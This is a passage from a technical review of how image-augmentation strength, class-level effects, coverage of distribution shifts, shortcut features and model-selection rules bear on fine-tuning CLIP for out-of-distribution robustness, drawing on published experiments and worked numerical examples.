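| 40° | 79.7% | 31.5% |
| 60° | 53.2% | 33.7% |
| 90° | 25.2% | 34.1% |

The model clearly forgot the first angle when the second was very different. Conflicting signs explain only part of this forgetting, because they barely increased between 60° and 90° while accuracy halved. The experiment also exaggerates the problem for RandAugment, which keeps mixing all the operations throughout training instead of applying them one after another in separate stages. At torchvision's default strength, two copies of an image that are each rotated once differ by at most 18°, and a 20° difference reduced accuracy only slightly here.

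Their fix compares the model's current weights with a copy saved k steps earlier. It then replaces the 80% of weights that have changed most with the average of their old and current values. The table gives results for AlexNet, a small network that Cho and Chunara trained on the photographs in PACS. "Replay" means storing altered images and training on them again.

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
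|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.43 | 42.74 | 42.02 | 46.39 |
| RandAugment | 49.05 | 41.77 | 57.52 | 49.45 |
| RandAugment with replay | 52.22 | 42.37 | 62.11 | 52.23 |
| RandAugment with weight averaging | 56.95 | 47.99 | 70.20 | 58.38 |

RandAugment's whole gain came from sketches. It lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on art and 1.0 on cartoons. Cugu and colleagues found a 12-point gain on art, but they used a different network and training set-up.

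Weight averaging recovered the loss on art and improved the other two styles. Both this result and the smaller gain from replay are consistent with forgetting. But Cho and Chunara did not try weight averaging without RandAugment. Averaging also helped in Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' experiments, and it helps CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning, so it may help whether or not the augmentations conflict. Choosing which weights to average seems to matter little. Averaging all of them gave 57.0% on PACS, assuming that two columns in the paper's comparison are swapped, as the other results indicate.

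The two studies differ on where RandAugment helps. The table shows its effect on OOD accuracy, in percentage points, with several training domains (Aminbeidokhti and colleagues) and with one (Cho and Chunara).

| Dataset | Several training domains | One training domain |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | +1.9 | +3.1 |
| VLCS | +1.4 | −4.4 |
| Office-Home | +0.2 | −3.9 |
| Terra Incognita | −3.1 | +2.7 |

RandAugment helped on Terra Incognita when there was only one training location, possibly because a single camera location offers little natural variation. But the same reasoning predicts larger gains with one training domain on VLCS and Office-Home, where accuracy fell. When the Office-Home training images were ordinary photographs, RandAugment raised accuracy on clip art by 5.3 points but lowered it by 9.7 on art and 7.1 on product images. It therefore helped with simplified drawings and hurt on art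 on both PACS and Office-Home. Colour and texture are misleading in some domains and useful in others, and Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with random convolutions.

### Losses on particular classes

The same trade-off occurs between classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with random crops of increasing strength. The strongest setting could keep as little as 8% of the picture. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40% and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

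When images were cropped, six pretrained networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, but recognised others less well once half of it was gone. Colour changes and blanked-out patches also affected classes unequally. Whether an operation preserves the label therefore depends on the class, and a single strength M for the whole dataset will be too strong for some classes and needlessly mild for others.

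The damage can carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained new classifiers on top of them for iNaturalist, a dataset covering 10,000 species. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% when the original ImageNet training had used random crops. Damage to the images cannot be the only cause of uneven effects, because weight decay, which penalises large weights and does not change the images, also helped some classes and hurt others.

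*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found that faulty labels had inflated the accuracy losses that augmentation causes in some classes. Many ImageNet pictures fit several classes but carry only one label. For the 50 worst-affected classes, accuracy fell by 5% under the original labels, but by only 1% when any correct label counted. The barn spider is a poor example of a class that augmentation harms, because the strongest crops gave the best accuracy on it under the corrected labels.

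Some of the harm was real, though, and much of it arose because augmentation had made classes more alike. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, and a model that learns to call this picture "car" will then mislabel some pictures of wheels. The remedy is to crop cars less rather than to change how wheels are cropped. Balestriero and colleagues had tried removing crops from the harmed classes, without success. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the augmentation strength for 50 classes that the model had begun to predict too often. Accuracy on the harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

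They also tested RandAugment on a small vision transformer, with values of M from 1 to 9. The strongest setting raised average accuracy by about 0.5% but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4%. At that setting, the model often confused classes that differ in colour or texture. Above M = 9, average accuracy dropped markedly as well. These are ID results for a network trained on ImageNet labels, and none of the class-level studies fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty on altered images.

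Later work has looked for ways to limit the damage. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies between classes and reports a training method that reduces this effect. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) found that TrivialAugment worked best with only the most effective operations for each task, and that performance gradually declined as less effective and harmful ones were added. Besides lowering the strength, a user can therefore drop operations that don't suit the data.

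### What a spoilt image teaches

The effect of a spoilt image depends on how the training loss uses it. For example, a classifier might have to separate lemons from limes using a photograph in which colour is the only reliable difference. A lemon pixel has red, green and blue values of (250, 220, 50). At torchvision's default strength, the colour operation can dull this to about (239, 217, 93), which is still yellow. At full strength, it can produce (214, 211, 194), which is almost grey.

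Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the clean photograph a 95% probability of being a lemon and the grey copy 70%. The pretrained model gives the grey copy only 50% because the colour is missing. The table compares three ways of training on the grey copy.

| Objective | Loss on the copy | Probability of "lemon" that minimises it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the original label | 0.36 | 100% |
| Match the pretrained model's output | 0.08 | 50% |
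| Agree with the prediction for the clean image | 0.20 | 95%, if that prediction stays fixed |

Keeping the original label trains the model to be certain of a class even when the augmented image doesn't contain enough information to identify it. If grey lemons and grey limes look the same and are equally common, the model can do no better than give each class 50%. With three lemons for every lime, it will learn to give any grey fruit a 75% chance of being a lemon, and may then misclassify limes in poor light. Training on labelled copies can harm rarer classes in this way. A large network can also fit the labels by memorising the bowl or the tabletop. Balestriero and colleagues prove more generally that if an operation changes the correct answer and the model still fits the original labels perfectly, the model must differ from the true function.

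Functional alignment with the pretrained output lets the model stay uncertain about the grey copy, but it would also pass on any mistake CLIP made about grey fruit.

**Clean prediction.** Agreement can do more damage than the table suggests, because the model can also reduce this penalty by becoming less certain about the clean photograph. Suppose every copy is grey and the two fruits are equally common. By symmetry, the model gives each grey copy 50%. If it gives the correct class a probability of p on clean photographs, its loss from the clean labels and the consistency penalty is

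−ln p + λ₂[p ln 2p + (1 − p) ln 2(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest at p ≈ 0.78 when λ₂ = 1, and at p ≈ 0.55 when λ₂ = 10. At p ≈ 0.55, the model still classifies the clean fruit correctly, but it has almost stopped using colour, so a slight change in lighting could cause an error. Training on labelled copies does not have this direct effect, because a model can be uncertain about grey fruit and confident about coloured fruit.

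In practice only a few copies would be this grey, so the effect would be weaker. An implementation can also hold the clean prediction fixed when it computes the penalty, so that the penalty adjusts only the prediction for the copy. Yuan and colleagues' published algorithm does not include this step. Their method applies the label loss only to clean images, so it avoids the first problem but can still have the other two.

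Some experiments support using a model's output as the target for augmented images. *Circumventing Outliers of AutoAugment with Knowledge Distillation* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that ImageNet accuracy rises and then falls as augmentation gets stronger. At the highest strength reported, a small EfficientNet did worse than without AutoAugment. Wei and colleagues then trained networks to match both the original label and a teacher network's output on each augmented image. With RandAugment, this raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 84.9% to 85.5%, and they report that the teacher helped most when augmentation was strong. However, their teacher had already learned the task, which CLIP may not have done.

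Lowering the confidence of the label is an alternative that takes less computation. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, reduced the label's target probability as the augmentation became stronger. This helped when they erased random rectangles, and it allowed them to erase larger areas. It also helped with individual TrivialAugment operations, but the benefit disappeared as they combined more of them. With the full set, no improvement exceeded the variation between runs. The most aggressive reduction in label confidence cut accuracy on corrupted images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 31.0% to 26.4%.

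One possible reason is that Siedel and colleagues set the target from the operation and its strength, regardless of the individual picture. Removing the colour makes a lemon much harder to recognise but hardly affects a zebra. A teacher network bases its target on the altered picture, so its confidence can stay high for the zebra and fall for the lemon.

### An experiment that could settle the question

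These studies change too many things at once to identify the best strength. Wei et al. and Kirichenko et al. varied the strength but measured in-distribution accuracy. Aminbeidokhti et al. measured out-of-distribution accuracy, but compared methods that differ in both strength and number of operations. All three trained on labelled augmented copies of images.

A better experiment would fine-tune the same CLIP model with two RandAugment operations per image and perhaps six values of M, from no change to torchvision's maximum. At each value, separate runs would use the augmented copies with their original labels, for functional alignment, and for functional consistency. The experiment would repeat each run several times and set the penalty weights without using OOD data. The tests should cover several natural shifts, such as ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, iWildCam and Camelyon17, and report accuracy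 for each class. People should also try to classify a sample of the augmented images, to show how often each value of M removes the evidence needed to identify the class.

If generalising to unseen domains requires strong augmentation, OOD accuracy should peak at a higher M than ID accuracy on most of these datasets. If lost information is the main problem, accuracy should fall first on classes that people can no longer recognise in the augmented images. Alignment should then still work at a higher M than consistency or labelled training, at least where CLIP's own predictions are good. If the best M differs widely between datasets, no default strength will be safe for a user without OOD data.

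## Whether the augmentation must resemble the real shift

A higher M makes RandAugment's changes larger, but it doesn't add new kinds of change. This is a serious limit if training helps only with changes close to those in the training images, but it matters little if varied changes make a model stable in general, as supporters of invented domains expect. Real OOD images may differ in ways that RandAugment cannot produce, so the method of Yuan and colleagues depends on something like the supporters' view.

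### The coverage condition

A short calculation shows when this replacement is certain to work. Let d(x) be the gap between the fine-tuned and pretrained models on an image x, such as |f_θ(x) − f₀(x)|², which is never negative. Let p(x) be the probability density of augmented images and q(x) the density of real OOD images. Then

E_q[d] = ∫ d(x) q(x) dx = ∫ d(x) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx ≤ C · E_p[d]

where E_q and E_p are averages over real and augmented images, and C is the largest value of the density ratio q(x)/p(x). The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x), and the last step replaces every ratio with the largest one. If C is moderate, a small average gap on augmented images guarantees a small average gap on real ones.

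Suppose there are only two kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Share of augmented images | Share of real OOD images | Ratio | Gap d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenery, odd lighting | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar scenery | 10% | 40% | 4 | 0.05 |

The average gap is 0.014 on augmented images and 0.026 on real ones. Since C = 4, the bound on the real gap is 4 × 0.014 = 0.056, about twice the measured value.

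Now suppose that the augmentation, like RandAugment, cannot produce unfamiliar scenery. The average gap on augmented images falls to 0.01, but that average no longer includes the gap on unfamiliar scenery. That gap could be as large as 2, the maximum squared difference between two sets of probabilities, so the average gap on real images could be as high as 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.806. No finite C exists, because the ratio for unfamiliar scenery is 0.4 divided by zero.

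*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes the same limit for classification error. If some target images fall where the source has none, nobody can consistently estimate the target error without further assumptions. Overlap alone does not ensure a finite C either. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that theories often assume a bounded ratio, which can fail in simple cases. For example, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1 overlap everywhere, but the ratio of their densities is e^(x − 1/2), which grows without limit.

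A weaker bound survives when d cannot exceed 2. For any chosen K,

E_q[d] ≤ K · E_p[d] + 2 · (share of real images where the ratio exceeds K)

A few poorly covered images therefore do limited harm, but a large share can make the guarantee worthless. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) finds a sharp threshold in a related problem, where a classifier may decline to answer. The classifier must answer at least a fraction β of all images, with an error rate of at most α on those it answers. If more than 1 − (1 − α)β of the target images lie outside the source's range, no procedure can reliably certify that the classifier meets both requirements, however much data is available. With at most 10% error and at least 80% of images answered, the threshold is 28%.

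None of this can be checked in advance for a new camera trap, because q is unknown until the photographs arrive. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) explains how researchers use the density ratio to reweight training examples to match the target distribution, but this also requires information about the target.

A small gap helps only where the pretrained model is right, because it also preserves CLIP's mistakes. *Uniformity First* (2025) found that zero-shot CLIP is vulnerable to the image corruptions in ImageNet-C, so its outputs on altered images can be poor targets.

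### Shared features can make up for missing images

The bound allows for the worst case, in which the gap on uncovered images is unrelated to the gap on covered ones. In a real network, the same weights process every image, so the two gaps are related.

Suppose two models differ only in their weight on one feature h, such as how stripy the picture is. Then f_θ(x) − f₀(x) = u·h(x), where u is the difference in weight, and d(x) = u²h(x)². If h is 1 on every augmented image and 3 on every real one, the two sets don't overlap and C is infinite. But d is still nine times as large on real images as on augmented ones, so reducing it on augmented images also reduces it on real ones.

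With several features, u and h(x) become vectors and the average gap is uᵀΣu, where Σ is the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ. The average gap on the real images is then at most a finite constant times the average gap on the augmented ones, if every direction in feature space found in the real images also occurs in the augmented ones. No such constant exists if the real images contain a feature that is always zero in the augmented ones, like x₂ in the earlier example of feature distortion.

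This condition is much easier to meet, because a photograph and a sketch can share features without looking alike. But it assumes that the features are fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes them. It also takes experiments, not mathematics, to find out which features a tilted photograph of a zebra shares with a drawing of one.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks much like ResNet-50 from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dog and car. Random guessing would be about 6% accurate. Each network was trained on one kind of distortion and beat human observers on it, but the benefit rarely carried over to other distortions.

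The most striking failure involved two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Uniform noise adds a random value to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either was close to chance on the other. Even a network trained on eight kinds of image, with one of the two noises left out, scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, though it did well on all eight kinds it was trained on. A network trained on the missing noise scored above 70% on it.

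Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, and point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half the images in each batch, and tuned the strength of the noise. This method beat almost every earlier defence on ImageNet-C. They then trained a second network to produce the most misleading noise, which also improved accuracy on corruptions other than noise. Accuracy on simulated snow rose when they made the noise form small patches by letting neighbouring pixels share it. The patches look like snow, so even this result partly supports the view that resemblance matters.

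In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked for the property that determines which corruptions augmentation helps with. High-frequency changes, such as noise, vary from pixel to pixel, while low-frequency changes, such as fog or lower contrast, affect large areas smoothly. The table gives accuracy in per cent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The last column is for networks trained on every corruption in the benchmark except the one being tested.

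| Test corruption | Plain training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment | All other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 93.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Lower contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 | 90.2 |

Training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on noise and pixelation but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the noise hiding fine detail, so that the network learns to rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. An augmentation can therefore make a model less robust to other kinds of change.

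AutoAugment improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions except pixelation, although Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations. RandAugment draws on a similar list of operations, so this is good evidence that a varied mixture avoids the worst trade-offs of a single distortion.

The last column is hard to reconcile with the near-chance results of Geirhos and colleagues. Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and here a network that had never trained on it scored 90%. Training on the other corruptions beat plain training in 12 of 13 cases. The strength of the distortions and the smaller, simpler images probably explain part of the difference. Many of the omitted corruptions also resembled one in the training set. For example, the network tested on shot noise had trained on speckle noise. The result shows that networks can generalise between similar corruptions,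 but it is weaker evidence of general stability.

Similarity in frequency is not enough, however. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average mix of frequencies as simulated fog. Training a network on this noise lowered its accuracy at recognising objects from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest.

### Measuring resemblance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured similarity in a network's own features. If φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer for an image x, they describe a transformation t by the average change it causes:

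F(t) = E[φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

They then draw many random transformations from an augmentation scheme and find the one whose F is closest to the average F of a corruption. They call the distance between these two values the minimal sample distance. A scheme can score well even if only a few of its transformations resemble the corruption.

They chose the nearest sample because rare examples seem to be enough. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise had almost disappeared from the mixture. The density-ratio bound is much more pessimistic, since C is at least 100 if only 1% of augmented images resemble the real ones. Networks trained with labels evidently learn more from rare examples than the bound guarantees, but nobody has shown that a penalty on the pretrained model's outputs works as efficiently.

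To test the measure, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine common operations, five geometric and four affecting colour. Augmentations closer to the corruption generally gave lower error, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, possibly because it varies so much between ordinary images that the features represent it poorly.

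Some similarities between augmentations and corruptions are surprising. Solarize resembles impulse noise because both create bright pixels. Sideways shifts resemble motion blur, but only when the program overlays several shifted copies. AugMix does this and RandAugment does not, so the same operations can cover different corruptions depending on how a program combines them.

Mintun and colleagues suspected that popular methods did well on ImageNet-C because their augmentations happened to resemble its corruptions. They built 30 new corruptions, including warps, sparkles and chequered patterns, and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C as a new benchmark. They set the corruption strengths so that a ResNet-50 with standard augmentation had about the same error on both benchmarks (58.1% and 57.7%). The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced those errors.

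| Added augmentation | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method had a higher error on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, and the increase ranged from 0.7 points for AutoAugment to 7.3 for Patch Gaussian. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase, so the new benchmark is not simply harder. Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while the broader methods kept more than half of theirs. These results give some support to both sides, because resemblance predicts the gain and a broader method is more likely to include something that resembles an unknown corruption.

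The remaining gains are uneven, though. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3%, compared with 57.4% for the baseline. An average over a few corruptions can therefore hide how narrow the benefit is.

Irrelevant operations seem to do little harm in these experiments, since adding many dissimilar augmentations raised error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it. That favours a broad list such as RandAugment's over a single operation, at least for corruptions. Mintun and colleagues also suggest that resemblance could explain why Hendrycks and colleagues found some transfer from synthetic to natural shifts while Taori and colleagues found little. The two groups used different sets of images, but this study did not measure their similarity.

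### Misleading features that survive the changes

Corruptions affect how an image looks, while many natural shifts change what is in it, such as the grass behind a cow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls a misleading cue of this kind a shortcut, and RandAugment leaves most such cues in the image.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying several shortcuts at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches it in 95%. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when one or both cues match the wrong class.

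| Training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| AugMix | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

CutMix reduced reliance on the object but tripled the loss from a wrong background. AugMix, the closest of these methods to RandAugment, hardly changed the result when both cues were wrong. Li and colleagues proposed the last method, which swaps backgrounds and objects between classes and trains a separate final layer on each kind of change. It worked far better, but it requires the user to know both shortcuts.

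Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to the test photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Zero-shot CLIP with the ViT-L/14 encoder lost only 4.4 points. However, its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, so it used the watermark as well. Pictures of cartons in LAION carry similar marks.

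The evidence that ordinary augmentation worsens the watermark problem is weak. In one comparison, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points with plain training and 38 with AugMix. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so the 8-point difference is four photographs. In a second comparison, with different training, the watermark raised accuracy more with plain training (40 points) than with AugMix (36). The results on UrbanCars are more convincing.

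*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how removing one shortcut can expose another. In a simple linear model, each cue adds its strength to a total if it points to the correct class and subtracts it if it points away, and the classifier is right if the total is positive. Varying a cue at random during training removes its influence. Suppose the animal has a strength of 1, the background 0.8 and a watermark 1.5. The table gives the total for images with misleading cues.

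| Misleading cue | Nothing varied | Background varied | Watermark varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Watermark | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Both | −1.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

At first, the model correctly classifies an image with a misleading watermark because the animal and background together outweigh the watermark. Varying the background in training removes the background's contribution, and the model then misclassifies the image. The worst total still improves, from −1.3 to −0.5. Alavi proves that, in this model, varying more cues in training never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. Training doesn't need to vary every cue if the animal outweighs the remaining ones, as it does here when only the watermark is varied.

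One method that Li and colleagues tested fits this pattern. It used labels for the background alone and cut the loss from a wrong background from 14.6 to 4.2 points. The loss from a wrong object rose from 11.3 to 26.9 points, while the loss with both wrong fell from 68.5 to 56.5. CutMix does not fit the pattern, since its worst group got worse, but the theorem requires a cue to be varied independently, and CutMix does this for neither cue.

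RandAugment doesn't meet that requirement either. It leaves the background and the watermark in place, and its stronger settings can weaken the animal's colour and texture. If the animal's strength in the example fell from 1 to 0.6, the total for an image with a misleading watermark would fall from 0.3 to −0.1. Training on more varied images could then make the model rely more on a shortcut.

Edits must also leave the object intact. In one of Alavi's simulations, with otherwise noiseless data, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples eventually reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero, because the model used the shortcuts to fit the faulty example. Regularisation made the model more tolerant of such errors. These results are for linear models, but Alavi reports the same general patterns in deep networks. Accuracy on the worst group improved as training covered more cues, and faulty edits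 harmed performance.

Alavi also derives an upper bound on any classifier's error on edited images. The bound is the error on ordinary images plus the rate at which the edits change the classifier's predictions, with a correction for faulty edits. It applies only to images produced by those edits and does not cover other shortcuts. Functional consistency has the same limitation, because it encourages stable predictions only under the changes RandAugment makes. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* and Alavi's paper mostly concern labelled training. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that it remains unclear how to remove shortcuts when a model is pretrained on general data and then fine-tuned.

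### What experiments on CLIP add

Recent work on CLIP has mostly compared test images with the pretraining data. Fanfei Li and colleagues, who created LAION-C, measured distance from LAION in CLIP's features and got about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. Accuracy was much lower on LAION-C. This fits the view that resemblance matters, but they also chose the strongest distortions to leave either people or a vision model guessing, so part of the drop in accuracy is deliberate.

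Pretraining data affects a model's robustness to some image changes more than others. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP ViT-L/14 models trained on different images. Their robustness to changes in hue and brightness varied greatly, but their robustness on ImageNet-R varied much less. A penalty that preserves CLIP's behaviour under colour changes could therefore help one version of CLIP more than another.

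*Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) measured how far different alterations to an image move its CLIP ViT-B/32 vector. Noise moved it far, while changes in brightness, contrast and perspective moved it very little. RandAugment has no noise operation, so this adds to the earlier concern that its milder images test little beyond CLIP's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

Augmentation can improve accuracy on shifts it does not resemble. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on 100 ImageNet classes with counterfactual images, chosen by examining which parts of a picture the model relied on. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points on noisy images, 2.1 on blurred images and 3.4 on images with altered brightness. It also rose by 3.2 points on unaltered images, so most of the improvement probably comes from a better classifier overall.

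None of these studies fine-tunes CLIP with a penalty on one kind of alteration and then measures the gap on another. The measurement would take little compute and no labels. After fine-tuning several models with functional alignment, a researcher could divide the average gap on real images from ImageNet-R, iWildCam or Camelyon17 by the average gap on RandAugment images. If the ratio were small on every dataset, augmented images would be working as substitutes even without closely resembling the real ones. If it rose with the distance between the real and augmented images in CLIP's features, resemblance would be the better guide to whether the substitution works. FRR-FT was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on sketches but less accurate on other renditions, which gives some reason to expect the second result.

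## Whether augmented images can be used to choose a model

Someone who fine-tunes without OOD data has no OOD images for computing the penalty or for deciding how much weight to give it, how strongly to augment images and when to stop training. ID accuracy is a poor guide to these decisions, as Wortsman and colleagues found when they compared learning rates. *PEER pressure* (2025), a study of training on a single domain, reports that accuracy on unseen domains fluctuates while a model trains on randomly augmented images, so the stopping time matters too. Augmented images might serve as a validation set, even if they are poor training material.

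Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing settings on the OOD test set itself, which overstates a method's benefit. Suppose that a new penalty has no effect, and that accuracy at the unseen hospital in Camelyon17 varies between runs with the standard deviation of 6.4 points that Koh and colleagues measured. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 runs will average about 12 points above the mean. A researcher who tries 20 settings of the penalty and compares the best one with a single run of plain fine-tuning would then typically report a large gain, even though the penalty does nothing.

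Choosing on the test set can also favour one method over another, even when both get the same number of tries. In their DomainBed comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for every algorithm. The algorithms included plain training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that suit the same classifier in every domain. On Colored MNIST, where the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain, plain training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8% when settings were chosen on the training domains. When settings were chosen on the test domain, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%. IRM can evidently reach 70%, but a user without test data would not know which setting achieves it.

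*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the difference between these two ways of choosing to measure how much test information may have leaked into a result. It recommends testing on several domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them.

### Selection rules and their assumptions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing a model.

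| Rule | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Hold out some images from each training domain and choose the model that is most accurate on them | The new domain resembles the training domains |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Train once without each domain, average the accuracies on the omitted domains, then retrain with the best settings on all of them | The training domains and the new domain come from the same wider population of domains |
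| Test-domain validation | Choose the model that is most accurate on held-out images from the test domain | Labelled images from the new domain are available |

They do not consider test-domain validation a fair way to compare methods, and include it to show how much better the choice of model could be.

Leave-one-domain-out validation, which seems closest to real use, did worse than the simpler training-domain validation. Averaged over seven datasets, plain training scored 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out, 67.0% with training-domain validation and 68.9% with test-domain validation. Most of the 3.2-point gap between the first two comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, training-domain validation leads by only 0.8 points. Leave-one-domain-out may do worse because each trial model trains on one domain fewer than the final model does.

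In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a more careful combination of the two rules. For each unseen domain, Zaveri scored a ResNet-18 with 64 combinations of settings and kept the 16 with the highest training-domain accuracy. From these, the rule chose the combination with the highest average on omitted domains after subtracting the standard deviation between those domains. Zaveri fixed this rule before trying it on two new datasets, Terra Incognita and a set of images of car interiors. The rule beat ordinary training-domain validation by 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, doing better on five unseen domains and worse on nine. Its choice had the better score on omitted domains in all 14 cases, so that score did not reliably predict performance on the new domain.

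A high correlation with real accuracy does not guarantee a good choice either. On VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri ranked all 64 combinations by their average accuracy on omitted domains. This ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking on the unseen domain, but its top combination was on average 2.1 points less accurate there than the best one. The score separated good combinations from bad ones but often misordered the top few, which matters because a user needs only the best one.

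Another option is to reserve a whole domain for validation, as *OoD-Bench* (2021) does with data that match neither the training nor the test distribution. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also reserves a domain, and in some experiments gives it a misleading correlation whose strength is between those in the training and test data. This works only if the researcher knows which way the data will shift and has another labelled domain. Someone fine-tuning on one hospital's slides has no domain to reserve or leave out, so altering those slides is one of the few ways to get a validation set that differs from the training data.

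### Ranking, estimating and training

Altered images can serve three purposes, and a kind that works for one may not work for the others. The table's figures are all made up. They show the accuracy, in per cent, of three models (A, B and C) on real out-of-distribution (OOD) images and on three kinds of altered image. The last column shows the change in real OOD accuracy, in percentage points, from training on each kind.

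| Images | A | B | C | Effect of training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real OOD images | 60 | 55 | 50 | – |
| Blurred copies | 90 | 85 | 80 | 0 |
| Recoloured copies | 57 | 58 | 49 | 0 |
| Tilted copies | 75 | 75 | 75 | +4 |

The blurred copies rank the models correctly but overestimate their accuracy by 30 points, so they would be good for choosing a model but bad for deciding whether it is safe to use. The recoloured copies estimate accuracy to within three points, but they rank B first, and choosing B would lower real accuracy by five points. The tilted copies cannot distinguish between the models and give a poor estimate for each, but they are the only ones worth training on, which is what functional alignment needs.

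### Validation on altered images

In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) tested a validation set of augmented images for models with only one training domain. They took 76 alterations from an image library, which sorts them into ten groups: arithmetic, artistic, blur, colour, contrast, convolutional, edges, geometric, segmentation and weather. They made ten copies of each held-out image and altered each copy with a random alteration from a different group. A model's score is its accuracy on all the copies.

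The score is misleading if the model has already trained on the same alterations. A model trained on images with artificial fog will do well on foggy copies, but that says little about its accuracy on a kind of image it has never met. Efthymiadis and colleagues found that the score overestimated such models. It also overrated the attention-consistency method of Cugu and colleagues, probably because that method trains on some of the same alterations. To keep training and validation separate, they divide the alterations by group:

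1. They split the ten groups into two halves.
2. For each candidate setting, they train a model on alterations from one half and measure its accuracy on copies made with the other half.
3. They swap the halves, train again and average the two scores.
4. They retrain with the best setting, using all ten groups.

This roughly doubles the training time. Methods that do not train on these alterations can skip the split.

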